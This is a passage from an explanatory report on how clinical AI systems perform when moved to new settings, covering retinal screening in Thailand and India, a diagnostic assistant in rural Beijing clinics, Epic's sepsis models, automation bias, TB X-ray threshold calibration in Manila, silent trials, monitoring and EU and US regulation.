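If every referred patient sees a specialist, rejections make the service slightly safer, since 97 sick patients get a referral instead of 96. But suppose that every patient the system flags goes, and only half of those with rejected photographs do, because nobody has told them they are ill. Then 10 or 11 of the 21 sick patients in that group would go undiagnosed, compared with only three missed by the system itself. Half may be optimistic. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2026) describes a randomised trial among young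 people with diabetes in which only 22% of those with an ordinary referral completed an eye examination, compared with all of those offered AI screening on the spot. Patients whose photographs are rejected don't get the benefit of an immediate result.

The rejection rate also varies widely between clinics. Retinal Physician gives a range of 8% to 39% for the nine-site Thai study, presumably from the best site to the worst. With the other assumptions unchanged, screening 1,000 patients would lead to 210 referrals at the lower rate and 476 at the higher. The nine sites together referred 31.5% of patients, whether for disease, ungradable photographs or poor eyesight.

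The example counts one photograph per patient, but most patients need one of each eye, and a failure in either can lead to a referral. If failures in the two eyes were unrelated, 38% of patients would have at least one rejected photograph. They are probably related, since the same nurse takes both pictures in the same room, which would put the true figure between 21% and 38%. The example also leaves out retakes, which would lower the figure.

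### India after 600,000 screenings

Google later licensed the model to partners in India and Thailand (HIT Consultant, October 2024). For Thailand, both *Effectiveness of AI-Based Tools in Detecting Diabetic Retinopathy* (2025) and Retinal Physician's review still rely on the nine-site study, whose data are more than six years old. The evidence from India is newer. By March 2025, when Brant and colleagues published their study, the system had screened more than 600,000 people in Tamil Nadu, mostly through the Aravind group of eye hospitals.

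The Indian service had better ways to handle a bad photograph. Staff took up to three pictures of each eye without drops, and if none was usable, they widened the pupils and tried again. At Aravind's small local centres, an ophthalmologist also reviewed cases remotely. To check the system, the researchers drew a random sample of photographs from 45 sites between 2019 and 2023, one from each of 4,537 patients. Three American ophthalmologists graded each photograph.

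For severe or proliferative disease, sensitivity was 97.0% and specificity 96.4%. The system graded four of these patients as moderate, but a moderate grade also led to a referral, so the researchers report that it missed no one in this group who needed one. The group had only 146 patients, so even if the true miss rate were 2%, there would be about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing no misses. The researchers also excluded photographs on which the three ophthalmologists did not reach a consensus, which removed some of the hardest cases. Among all patients with sight-threatening disease, 3.7% got no referral, in every case because the system missed macular oedema.

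The system rejected 20.9% of the photographs, about the same share as in the Thai clinics several years earlier. The ophthalmologists could not grade 13.1%. The published percentages imply that for 12 of the 146 patients with severe or proliferative disease, the system rejected photographs that the ophthalmologists could read. These patients still qualified for a referral, but only because the system had rejected their photographs, and nothing indicated to them or the clinic that their cases were urgent.

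The system rejected 32.5% of photographs from patients over 60, compared with 14.9% from younger patients. Brant and his co-authors suspect the causes are clouding inside the eye, as in a cataract, and pupils that don't open fully. Better lighting would not fix either problem. A hospital could relax the quality check, but the model would then grade poorer photographs and probably make more mistakes. The right balance depends on local conditions. Rejecting many photographs is workable if there is an ophthalmologist in the next room, but not if the nearest one is 100 km away.

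The researchers estimate that the system has led to referrals for at least 22,200 people with severe or proliferative disease since 2019. They calculated this by applying the sample's 3.7% prevalence to 600,000 screenings. The study did not follow patients to find out how many saw a specialist or received treatment in time to save their sight.

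## Decision support in rural Chinese clinics and why clinicians override advice

Thai nurses were using a model built by an American company, but a system can run into similar trouble in the country where it was built. In early 2019, all 18 basic clinics in Pinggu, a rural part of Beijing, began using a Chinese diagnostic assistant called Brilliant Doctor. *"Brilliant AI Doctor" in Rural China* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021), based on research that summer, found that clinicians rarely used it.

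The researchers had no ties to the developer. They spent ten days in six of the clinics and interviewed 22 clinicians, four of whom specialised in traditional Chinese medicine. The other 12 clinics did not take part, and the heads of the six helped recruit the participants, so the sample may not be typical. The study does not report how often anyone opened the system or how often its advice was right.

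### Brilliant Doctor in Pinggu

Brilliant Doctor opened in a window beside the patient's electronic record. As the doctor typed in symptoms, it listed possible diagnoses with a confidence score for each. For one patient, it listed a heart attack at 54% and an inflamed stomach at about 3%. It also suggested tests and drugs, warned of risky prescriptions and showed similar cases from leading research hospitals. Instead of typing, the doctor could click through about 50 screening questions, and the system then wrote the record.

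Clicking through the questions took at least ten minutes, but a typical visit lasted two to four. A doctor in these clinics saw about 75 patients a day, which would take twelve and a half hours at ten minutes each. Doctors therefore typed while the patient talked, often with other patients crowding the room, and had usually settled on a diagnosis by the time they finished typing the symptoms. They skipped many questions about earlier illnesses and current drugs. Brilliant Doctor needed those answers, so its suggestions were based on incomplete records.

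About 80% of patients came for a repeat prescription or a hospital referral. A list of possible diagnoses was no help in these visits, so doctors used a saved template.

The advice also depended on equipment and drugs that the clinics didn't have. The clinics could run blood tests, urine tests and ECGs, but none had a CT scanner. One clinician described an older man who was short of breath after flu and might have had pneumonia. Brilliant Doctor could suggest the right scan, but the clinician already knew that the man had to go to a hospital for it. The system also wasn't connected to the clinic's pharmacy, so doctors kept handwritten lists of the drugs in stock that week.

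The rules sometimes barred doctors from following Brilliant Doctor's advice even when it was correct. A doctor in a basic clinic who suspected hypertension could record only that the patient had high blood pressure and needed further examination, because the diagnosis had to come from a larger hospital. Brilliant Doctor also did not account for patients' income or insurance, although many patients were poor and doctors usually discussed the cost before prescribing. Some patients used another person's insurance card, which presumably put their visits in that person's medical history.

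Clinicians outside internal medicine got less from the system. Surgeons complained that it handled wounds and fractures poorly, and it had no codes for diagnoses in traditional Chinese medicine.

These clinics belonged to the same national health system as the research hospitals whose cases Brilliant Doctor displayed. In 2019, China had about 888,000 basic clinics and 34,000 larger hospitals. A breathless patient who would get a scan in a city hospital gets a referral letter in Pinggu, which is concept shift within one country. The clinics also see a different mix of diseases. Developers could fix part of the problem by giving each system a list of its clinic's tests, drugs and permitted diagnoses, but this would not give doctors more time with each patient.

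Even so, 18 of 20 participants thought the system already helped with some of their work (the paper doesn't explain why the total is 20 and not 22). They liked looking up drugs in its medical reference, and some read the similar cases when no patients were waiting. Others used the suggested diagnoses to check their own or to think of diseases they seldom saw. Doctors could choose when to spend time on most of these uses. Several participants wanted an assistant that would do preparatory work, such as asking patients screening questions in the lobby.

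### When ignoring an alert makes sense

Clinicians in richer places ignore advice too. Wang and her co-authors cite research in which they dismissed up to 96% of a system's alerts. Whether that is careless depends on what a check would achieve:

value of checking = P(alert is right) × P(clinician would otherwise have missed it) × benefit of acting − cost of checking

The first factor is small if most alerts are false, and the second is small if the alerts are correct but tell doctors what they already know. Advice that nobody can carry out, such as ordering a CT scan in a clinic without a scanner, has little or no benefit.

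Advice is easier to check when the system gives its reasons. Brilliant Doctor marked some drug warnings "proceed with cautions" and others "critically forbidden", but often did not explain the danger. If a warning identifies an interaction between two drugs, a doctor can judge it in seconds. Otherwise, the doctor has to look up the reason or guess.

### The Epic sepsis model at Michigan

The best-documented example of these problems is an American warning system for sepsis. Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software, released the model in 2018. It scored hospital patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

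The model's AUROC there was 0.63, whereas Epic claimed at least 0.76 in its information sheet, according to Healthcare Innovation. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The model caught 843 of these cases and missed 1,709 (67%). It raised an alert in 6,971 stays, about 12% of which involved sepsis.

The Michigan validation also recorded whether patients with sepsis received timely antibiotics, meaning no later than three hours after sepsis began. The table combines the validation's counts with Healthcare Innovation's report that 60% of the missed patients received them in time. Figures marked "about" are calculated from that rounded percentage.

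| Patients with sepsis | Antibiotics in time | Antibiotics late or not at all | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 660 | 183 | 843 |
| No alert | about 1,030 | about 680 | 1,709 |
| Total | about 1,690 | about 860 | 2,552 |

An alert could have helped most in the 183 cases where treatment was late, which is one for every 38 stays with an alert. If each check took ten minutes, staff would spend more than six hours on checks for each of those patients. That time might be worth spending to treat sepsis sooner, but only if the hospital had enough staff and they recognised the sepsis when they looked. Re-examining a patient at every alert would take far more time. According to Healthcare Innovation, clinicians who did this would need 109 evaluations to find one patient who developed sepsis within four hours.

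The model also missed more of the patients for whom doctors most needed an alert. It flagged only about 21% of the patients whom doctors did not treat in time, compared with about 39% of those they did. This is probably because of how Epic built it. Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, explained that Epic had used billing codes to decide which past patients had sepsis, and had dated its onset from when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that doctors had recognised, at about the time they recognised it. Its inputs also included antibiotics, which doctors often order because they already suspect an infection.

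A later Michigan study tested this suspicion. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* reports that the model did no better than a coin toss when the researchers used only data from before patients with sepsis received treatment or medical tests.

### Epic's reply and the second version

Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes Epic's reply to the 2021 study. Epic objected that the researchers had picked a low alert threshold, which suits a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one to reduce false alarms. Epic also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

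Epic was right that a threshold should suit the people who respond to the alerts. But the threshold in the study was within the company's recommended range, and the model still missed two thirds of the cases. A higher threshold would have made it miss more. The AUROC would have stayed at 0.63 because it doesn't depend on the threshold. Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, which found that use of its system was associated with a 4% reduction in deaths from sepsis. That reduction could have had other causes, such as better sepsis care in general.

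Epic released a new sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 visits and stays at four American health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old model on the same patients. At thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases in each health system, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new model had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% of those flagged by the old one.

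This is a large improvement, although most alerts are still false. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that would develop within 12 hours. Suppressing repeat alerts for eight hours reduced the number of alerts but did not make the remaining ones more accurate. All four systems had adjusted the model to their own patients beforehand, so the study can't show how the model performs without that step. Even after this adjustment, the score threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory in Atlanta.

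The test also left out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival, before they had a blood count, because the new model's scores are unreliable without one. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. The share could be higher at a hospital with a slower laboratory.

How researchers count predictions also makes a large difference. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied the new model in 31,951 hospital stays. The AUROC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score before sepsis began, but 0.62 when they judged every prediction separately. The positive predictive value fell from 14.5% to 4%. A nurse answers alerts one at a time, so the lower figures are probably closer to what she experiences.

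As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 healthcare organisations used the new model for live predictions and more than 100 still used the old one.

### Accepting wrong advice

Clinicians can also make the opposite mistake of following wrong advice, which researchers call automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* measured it in a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on language models that included how to evaluate the models' output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary references. The researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations given to half the doctors.

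Doctors given sound advice scored 84.9% on average for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given partly faulty advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. This gap understates the effect of faulty advice, because only half of the second group's recommendations contained errors. If that group did as well as the other on the three cases with sound advice, it must have averaged about 62% on the three with faulty advice.

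Using the advice was optional, and about 70% of participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether partly faulty advice was worse than none. A real system also wouldn't normally be wrong half the time, and doctors who saw that many errors in practice might learn to distrust it.

Experience offers some protection against bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. In Pinggu, one clinician thought Brilliant Doctor would be most useful to junior doctors, but they are also the least able to notice a bad suggestion.

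### What an acceptance rate can hide

Vendors and hospitals often track how much of a system's advice clinicians accept, but the right acceptance rate depends on how often the advice is correct. If doctors at Michigan had known which of the old model's alerts were true, they would have acted on 12% and overridden 88%. Generalists in Mongolia, by contrast, accepted nearly all of Watson's cancer advice, though they lacked the training to judge it.

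An acceptance rate, like Watson's agreement rates, means little without the correct answers. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026) included the correct answers for 1,300 assessments of ear images. Clinicians first made their own diagnosis, then saw the system's and gave a final answer. They initially disagreed with the system in 499 cases and accepted its diagnosis in 395 of them (79%). Accepting it usually helped, since 379 of those 395 final diagnoses were correct. When clinicians rejected the system's advice, only 33 of their 104 final diagnoses were correct.

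The high acceptance rate was therefore mostly justified, but clinicians sometimes gave up a correct diagnosis. The published counts imply that the clinician was initially right and the system wrong in between 41 and 46 of the disagreements. In 13 of those cases, the clinician ended up with a wrong answer. Professors accepted the system's diagnosis less often than trainees did (66% against about 80%), but fewer than half of their rejections led to a correct diagnosis, so being more sceptical did not reliably help them identify the system's mistakes.

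A low acceptance rate is just as hard to interpret, because doctors who override an alert may only be postponing action. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) examined 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode 60% of them and had to choose a reason from a list. In 283 cases they said they would measure the blood pressure again, which is sensible because a single reading can mislead. In another 188 they planned to review the patient's records, and in 179 to talk to the patient. These three reasons account for almost nine in ten overrides. Some doctors may have picked whichever option was easiest to click, and the recorded reasons don't show whether they followed through. In typed comments, doctors gave other reasons, such as that the patient couldn't tolerate the recommended drug or that they believed another doctor should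 deal with the problem.

### What clinicians say they want

Surveys from 2026 suggest that general hostility to AI is not the main reason clinicians decline its advice. The American Medical Association's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* reports that 81% of the nearly 1,700 doctors who responded to its survey used AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023. However, doctors can use AI in their practices without taking its advice on a diagnosis.

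Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use* (2026) gives more detail about their doubts. Among the clinicians surveyed, 74% worried about losing their own skills through overreliance on AI, 74% worried about invented or irrelevant information in its answers, and 77% said they checked what it told them. Sources displayed within the workflow appealed to 72% of doctors and 59% of nurses, and about half of clinicians wanted the system to be required to show detailed reasoning. Wolters Kluwer sells UpToDate, a reference clinicians use for such checks, so it has a commercial interest in these findings.

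A smaller study of acute care, *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2026), found a similar wish to understand the advice. Of its respondents, 79% agreed that knowing how AI produces its output increases trust, but only 47% agreed that AI systems give reliable and accurate insights. These surveys cover views of AI in general, not clinicians' reasons for rejecting particular advice. The reasons recorded in the blood pressure alert come closer to explaining those decisions, and many concern the patient or the visit rather than the technology.

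Giving clinicians the explanations they ask for could make advice quicker to check, but it could also make them more likely to accept a bad recommendation if it comes with a plausible reason. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), a review of 45 papers, found that explanations increased clinicians' trust and could do so even when the advice was wrong.

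Another approach is to show how likely each piece of advice is to be right. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) tested this with 72 doctors, six vignettes and recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on the average rating from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than doctors who saw only the recommendations, though the true effect could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points.

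The traffic light works only if the other models detect the error. They may well detect one that researchers have planted, but they are less likely to detect a mistake they all make, such as the American default in the neuroradiology study. A French doctor could then see a green light beside a recommendation that conflicts with the French guideline.

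## Setting local thresholds for tuberculosis X-ray software

The hospital and the company disagreed about how high a patient's score should be before Epic's first sepsis model raises an alert. Many tuberculosis (TB) screening programmes have to set a similar threshold for software that reads chest X-rays, known as computer-aided detection (CAD). Many CAD products come without a recommended threshold.

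TB in the lungs often leaves marks on an X-ray, such as cloudy patches or cavities. The software, typically a neural network trained on X-rays with known answers, gives each X-ray a score from 0 to 100 (or 0 to 1). People who score above the threshold give a sputum sample, and a laboratory tests it for the bacteria to determine whether they have TB, often with a rapid molecular test called Xpert.

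A higher score means TB is more likely, but how much more depends on the product, its version and the people being X-rayed. A score of 32 does not mean a 32% chance of TB. In a Manila programme described below, only about 3.5% of sputum tests were positive among people who scored between 32 and 35.

### Why thresholds differ between places

WHO's *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters*, a 2021 toolkit for national TB programmes, lists reasons why a threshold that works in one place can fail in another. TB causes fewer cavities in people with HIV, so some get low scores despite having TB. Scarring from past TB is common and can produce high scores in people who have recovered. Smoking and lung diseases other than TB also affect the X-ray image, and some products seem less accurate in people over 55. A different X-ray machine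 can also shift scores, because its detector and settings change the contrast of the image.

The right threshold also depends on how people come to be screened. Among patients who visit a clinic with a cough, 10% to 20% typically have TB, and their disease tends to be advanced. A van that offers X-rays to a whole neighbourhood usually finds TB in fewer than 5% of people, and the cases are milder. Milder disease gives lower scores, which is a reason to lower the threshold, but lower prevalence means more tests for each case found, which is a reason to raise it.

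The X-ray threshold for further testing depends on how common TB is, as the correction in the first section shows. Suppose a programme is willing to run up to 50 tests to find one more case, so it tests anyone with at least a 2% chance of TB. In a clinic where 15% of patients have TB, a patient still has a 2% chance of TB if their X-ray result is nearly nine times as likely in people without TB as in people with it. In a neighbourhood where 1% have TB, the result has to be about twice as likely in people with TB as in people without it to reach that 2% chance.

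This calculation assumes that the laboratory can run every test that is worth its cost. Often it can't, and the threshold must then be high enough that the number of people sent for testing each day doesn't exceed the number of tests available, however many people with tuberculosis score below it.

### The World Health Organization's procedure

Since 2021, WHO has said that programmes may use computer-aided detection (CAD) software in place of human readers for people aged 15 and over, both for screening and for deciding which patients with symptoms need a test. The recommendation is conditional and based on low-certainty evidence. WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale* states that the accuracy figures could not be pooled across products or evaluations. WHO's guideline (2025) kept the recommendation unchanged. EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection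 of TB* (2025) reports that WHO approved the six products that year after an independent assessment. WHO still does not recommend CAD for children under 15, and anyone who screens positive needs a confirmatory test before treatment.

The evaluations behind the 2021 recommendation found that the accuracy of the same product at the same threshold varied substantially between settings. WHO therefore calls it essential to calibrate even an approved product's threshold for each setting and population.

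In the toolkit's method, the programme first decides where it will use the software, since a city hospital and a screening van for miners may need separate studies. It then gives everyone in the study both an X-ray and a laboratory test, whatever the X-ray shows. If only people with high scores had the test, nobody would know how many cases the software had missed. An online tool then uses the scores, test results, local prevalence and price of a test to calculate the cases found, cases missed, tests needed and cost at every possible threshold.

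The number of sick people needed for the study depends on how precisely the programme wants to know the sensitivity:

sick people needed = 1.96² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ margin of error²

To estimate a sensitivity of about 70% to within five percentage points, a study needs 323 people with TB. That means enrolling 1,615 people in a clinic where 20% of patients have TB, or 16,150 in a neighbourhood where 2% of people have it. At the toolkit's assumed price of $13 a test, the tests would cost about $21,000 in the clinic and $210,000 in the neighbourhood, the kind of setting where evidence is most limited.

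A cheaper design takes 323 known cases from existing records and compares them with 323 people without TB. But cases from a hospital's records tend to be advanced and easy to see on an X-ray. If a programme used them to set the threshold for a screening van, it would overestimate how many of the milder cases the software would catch. WHO therefore accepts existing records only if the people in them resemble those the programme will screen.

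The toolkit's fictional example is a prison system in which 3,000 people have TB and a test costs $20. A threshold of 10 would miss only 14 of them (0.5%, though the toolkit prints 0.05%) but would require about 92,000 tests, costing $1.8 million. A threshold of 99 would cost $63,000 and miss 93% of the cases. The online tool also calculates Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. The threshold with the highest index is one possible compromise, but the toolkit rightly warns against relying on the index alone. It gives equal weight to missing 10% of the sick and needlessly testing 10% of the healthy, whatever a test costs and however many people are healthy.

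The programme should recheck the threshold whenever the software changes, because scores can differ substantially between versions of the same product. Running the new version on stored X-rays with known test results costs almost nothing. To allow for this, the toolkit's model consent form includes a request to let researchers reuse participants' X-rays.

Few programmes seem to have followed such a procedure in the early years. *Early user perspectives on using computer-aided detection software* describes programmes' methods for choosing a threshold as diverse and unstructured. The Stop TB Partnership's *Implementation Guide of Computer Aided Detection (CAD)* lists four strategies, ranging from a full research study to "set and forget".

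### A threshold for one district of Manila

Médecins Sans Frontières used a compromise method to set the threshold for version 7 of CAD4TB, a Dutch product, when it screened people from a truck with an X-ray machine in Tondo, a crowded and poor district of Manila. Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues (2026), who describe the method in *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding*, considered WHO's method the most rigorous but too demanding for some programmes.

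The team began with 641 X-rays taken before the software arrived. Radiologists had sent 35% of the people in these X-rays for a test. At a threshold of 27, the software would have sent the same share, and the team started slightly lower, at 25, to miss fewer cases. This kept the laboratory's workload close to its previous level, but it did not ensure that the software would pick the same people as the radiologists, or the people who had tuberculosis.

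The truck screened up to 87 people a day, and the laboratory could take 30 samples a day from those the software referred, so the software could refer about 35% of the people screened. In the first two weeks it referred 33 of 88 people (37.5%), and the team raised the threshold to 28. A sample of 88 is too small to show that the true rate was above 35%, since it could plausibly have been anywhere from about 27% to 48%. Over the next eight months, the software referred 32.6% of nearly 8,000 people, which was below the 35% limit.

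The team then looked at how many tests a higher threshold would avoid and how many cases it would miss. The figures in the table are calculated from their counts of people who had scored at least 28 and given a sample. The last column shows how many extra tests the programme needed to find each additional case when the threshold was lowered from the value in the row above.

| Threshold | Tests | Cases found | Extra tests per extra case |
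|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 639 | 252 | – |
| 50 | 854 | 291 | 6 |
| 40 | 1,255 | 314 | 17 |
| 32 | 1,816 | 333 | 30 |
| 28 | 2,218 | 340 | 57 |

(The paper prints 29 cases for the threshold of 50, but its other figures imply 291.)

The manufacturer recommended a threshold of 60 for this version. In Tondo, it would have saved 1,579 tests but missed 88 of the 340 cases, or 26%. The 15.5% given in the paper's discussion counts only the cases missed by raising the threshold from 50 to 60. Lowering it from 60 to 50 takes only six tests for each extra case found, or about $72 at WHO's assumed price. The last step, from 32 to 28, takes 57 tests per extra case, or about $750. The team decided this was too much and moved to 32, saving 402 tests and missing seven cases.

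Whether the decision was right depends on what happened to the 402 tests, which amount to about 13 days of the laboratory's capacity for the truck. If the laboratory had used them for more people screened by the truck, or for patients from its other health centres, it would probably have found more than seven cases. If the machines stood idle, the programme saved money but found fewer people with TB. The share of screened people who tested positive fell from 4.9% to 4.2%. Seven missed cases would explain a drop of only about 0.1 percentage points, so chance or a difference between neighbourhoods probably contributed.

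The table also leaves out most people who scored below 28, because the team tested them only if they had symptoms or a radiologist was worried. While the threshold was 28, about 5,400 people scored below it. If one in 200 of them had TB, the programme would have missed most of those 27 cases. Testing a random tenth of these people would have taken about 540 tests and found perhaps three cases, enough for a rough estimate. *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* notes that there are few data on such people. Most earlier studies either evaluated the software in clinic patients with symptoms or tested people without symptoms only if their X-rays looked suspicious.

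*Beyond overall accuracy* describes a similar trade-off in a large Philippine project that used another product, qXR, which scores X-rays from 0 to 1. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.68 increased the estimated share of tests saved from 25% to 42%, but also increased the share of cases missed from 4.4% to 10%. Dividing the Tondo threshold by 100 would not necessarily give an equivalent threshold for this project, because a score of 0.32 on qXR need not mean the same as 32 on CAD4TB.

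The staff in Tondo at first resisted any loss of sensitivity. According to Carnimeo and colleagues, they accepted it after test results broken down by score showed that a higher threshold would miss very few cases. Interviews also suggested that staff trusted the software more because they could adjust it when the data justified a change. The doctors using Brilliant Doctor in Pinggu did not have this kind of control.

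### What a new threshold can repair

Changing the threshold changes which patients get a test, but not how the software ranks them. It can therefore correct a shift only if the software still ranks sick people above healthy ones about as well as before.

| Shift | Can a new threshold repair it? |
|---|---|
| Prevalence shift | Yes, because sick and healthy patients score as before and only their numbers have changed |
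| Recording shift that moves all scores up or down | Yes, for example when a new version gives everyone lower scores |
| Recording shift that hides the signs of disease | No, for example when a blurred X-ray no longer shows a small cavity |
| Covariate shift | Partly, if the software ranks patients well within each group and each group gets its own threshold |
| Concept shift | Only if the new rule draws a stricter or looser line along the same scale |

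Where HIV or past TB is common, a programme may want separate thresholds for different groups. But it must know which group each person belongs to and have enough people in each. In WHO's example, a country that wants one threshold for people with HIV and another for everyone else needs 323 people with TB and 323 without in each group, or 1,292 in all. The team in Tondo could not have set separate thresholds by HIV status because it had no reliable data on HIV.

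Changing the threshold usually can't fix concept shift. A lower threshold works when two countries treat the same disease but one starts treatment at a lower predicted risk. It can't reconcile the British and international criteria for diabetes in pregnancy, because some women meet only the British criteria and others meet only the international ones. Nor can it correct a language model that recommends the American scan in a French hospital, because the model's error is in the type of scan it recommends, not in a score that a threshold could adjust for.

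### Testing an imported system before using it

A hospital can apply much the same procedure to any system from abroad. The easiest steps come first, because they need no patient data. The hospital writes down which patients the system is for, who will act on its output and what they will do. It then compares the guideline the system follows with its own, decision by decision, and checks that the tests and drugs the system recommends are available locally. These checks would have revealed many of the problems with Watson for Oncology in South Korea and China. If the guidelines conflict on common decisions, the hospital can end the evaluation there, because the system needs to be changed.

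The hospital's next step is to find out how much its patients differ from those in the training data. Azizmalayeri and colleagues suggest a method that does not require the developer to share any patient records. The developer trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses each record and then tries to reconstruct it. The network makes larger errors on patients unlike those in the training data, so the hospital can identify such patients by running it on its own records.

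The hospital then runs a silent trial, using the system on live patients without showing clinicians its output. This way, mistakes can't harm anyone, and the output can't influence the outcomes used to judge it. A silent trial is also more realistic than a test on old records, because results arrive late or not at all, as they will in daily use. The hospital must judge the output that was available when a doctor could still have acted on it. When researchers judged Epic's sepsis model this way, it did no better than chance.

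WHO's formula can be used to estimate how long such a trial should last. To measure a sensitivity of about 80% to within five percentage points, the hospital needs 246 patients with the condition. If 5% of its patients have it, the hospital needs to include 4,920 patients in total, which would take more than three months at 50 a day. As in Tondo, it also has to find out whether the patients the system did not flag have the condition. If it can't check all of them, it can check a random sample and scale up the result.

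A silent trial can't show how people respond to the AI's advice, because nobody sees it. In Thailand, it would have revealed the problem of rejected eye photographs before any patient made a needless journey, but not that nurses would discourage patients from taking part. A small supervised pilot has to follow the silent trial.

If the results show that the system ranks patients well but its risk estimates are too high or too low, the hospital can recalibrate them, using the prevalence correction or a comparison with local outcomes. If it ranks patients badly, someone has to fine-tune or retrain it on local records, or the hospital should reject it. It makes sense to set a threshold only after this, because recalibration changes the scores the threshold applies to. The threshold should reflect how many alerts the staff can answer as well as how many cases they are willing to miss.

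### Monitoring after adoption

A system that passed its trial can still get worse when a hospital buys new equipment, the supplier updates the software or a guideline changes. In Tondo, the team tracked the share of people referred and the share of tests that were positive. If referrals suddenly rise but the number of positive tests does not, the cause may be a new machine rather than more disease.

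Most hospitals don't record enough about their AI systems to notice such changes. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes MedLog, a standard record for every use of a medical model. Each record has nine parts, including the model's version, input and output and, where possible, the patient's outcome. The team tried it in four projects in Switzerland, Vietnam and the United States.

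The Swiss trial monitored a model that warns of failing circulation or breathing in an intensive care unit in Bern. Doctors had complained of frequent alarms just after patients arrived, and in the logs from 212 admissions, 16.5% of all alarms did come in the first hour. Alarms in that hour were about as common among patients who stayed stable as among those who later deteriorated. The hospital stopped sending first-hour alarms, which probably did little harm because doctors are already at the bedside when a patient arrives.

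The logs also showed a fault that no doctor had reported. The model's estimate of risk fell as the time since a patient's last laboratory test grew, even for patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. This is the same kind of mistake made by the hypothetical model that treated a missing lactate result as a sign that the patient was well. At a hospital that tests its patients less often than Bern, the model would presumably underestimate the risk for many more of them. Doctors are unlikely to discover such a fault on their own, because the model raises no alarm for the patients it misses.

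During monitoring, unlike in a silent trial, doctors act on alerts and so change the outcomes. If an alert leads to treatment that prevents a patient's collapse, the log shows an alert with no collapse, which looks like a false alarm. A hospital that doesn't allow for this when counting false alarms could switch off a system that is working. In Bern, doctors also ordered more laboratory tests after an alert, so the model's output changed the data it received next.

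### What the law requires

Article 10(4) of the European Union's 2024 AI Act requires the data sets used to train, validate and test a high-risk system to take account of the particular "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which people are meant to use it, to the extent that the system's purpose requires. A medical device that contains AI generally counts as high-risk if an outside body must assess it before sale, which is the case for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment.

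Under Article 42, the authorities presume that a system satisfies Article 10(4) if its developers have trained and tested it on data that reflect its intended setting. This presumption does not cover the Act's separate accuracy requirement. The Act also does not specify how narrowly to define a geographic setting, so a developer might claim that German data reflect Europe, although French hospitals image strokes differently and Dutch hospitals restrict chemotherapy that others allow.

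These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed their start from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until the duties apply, devices still have to meet the EU's medical device rules, which require clinical evidence but include nothing specific about training data.

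The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may approve a high-risk device on foreign clinical data alone if the data apply to "the U.S. population and U.S. medical practice", the investigators are competent, and the FDA can confirm that the data are valid, by inspection if necessary (21 CFR 814.15). The reference to medical practice is useful because it covers concept shift as well as differences between patients. But the rule applies to premarket approval, the strictest route to market. Most AI devices take an easier route, in which the manufacturer shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

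The American rule sets no requirements for where training data come from, so a model trained entirely in Taiwan could satisfy it with a good trial in Ohio. This seems reasonable, since such a trial would reveal most of the harm that foreign training data could do. The European rule covers training as well as testing, which may catch problems earlier but could also burden a developer whose foreign data work well.

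Both rules apply mainly to the manufacturer. The AI Act will also require hospitals to follow the instructions for use, monitor the system and, where they control the input data, make sure those data suit the system's purpose. Neither rule requires a hospital to run a silent trial or set its own threshold.

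## Language-model decision support in African primary care

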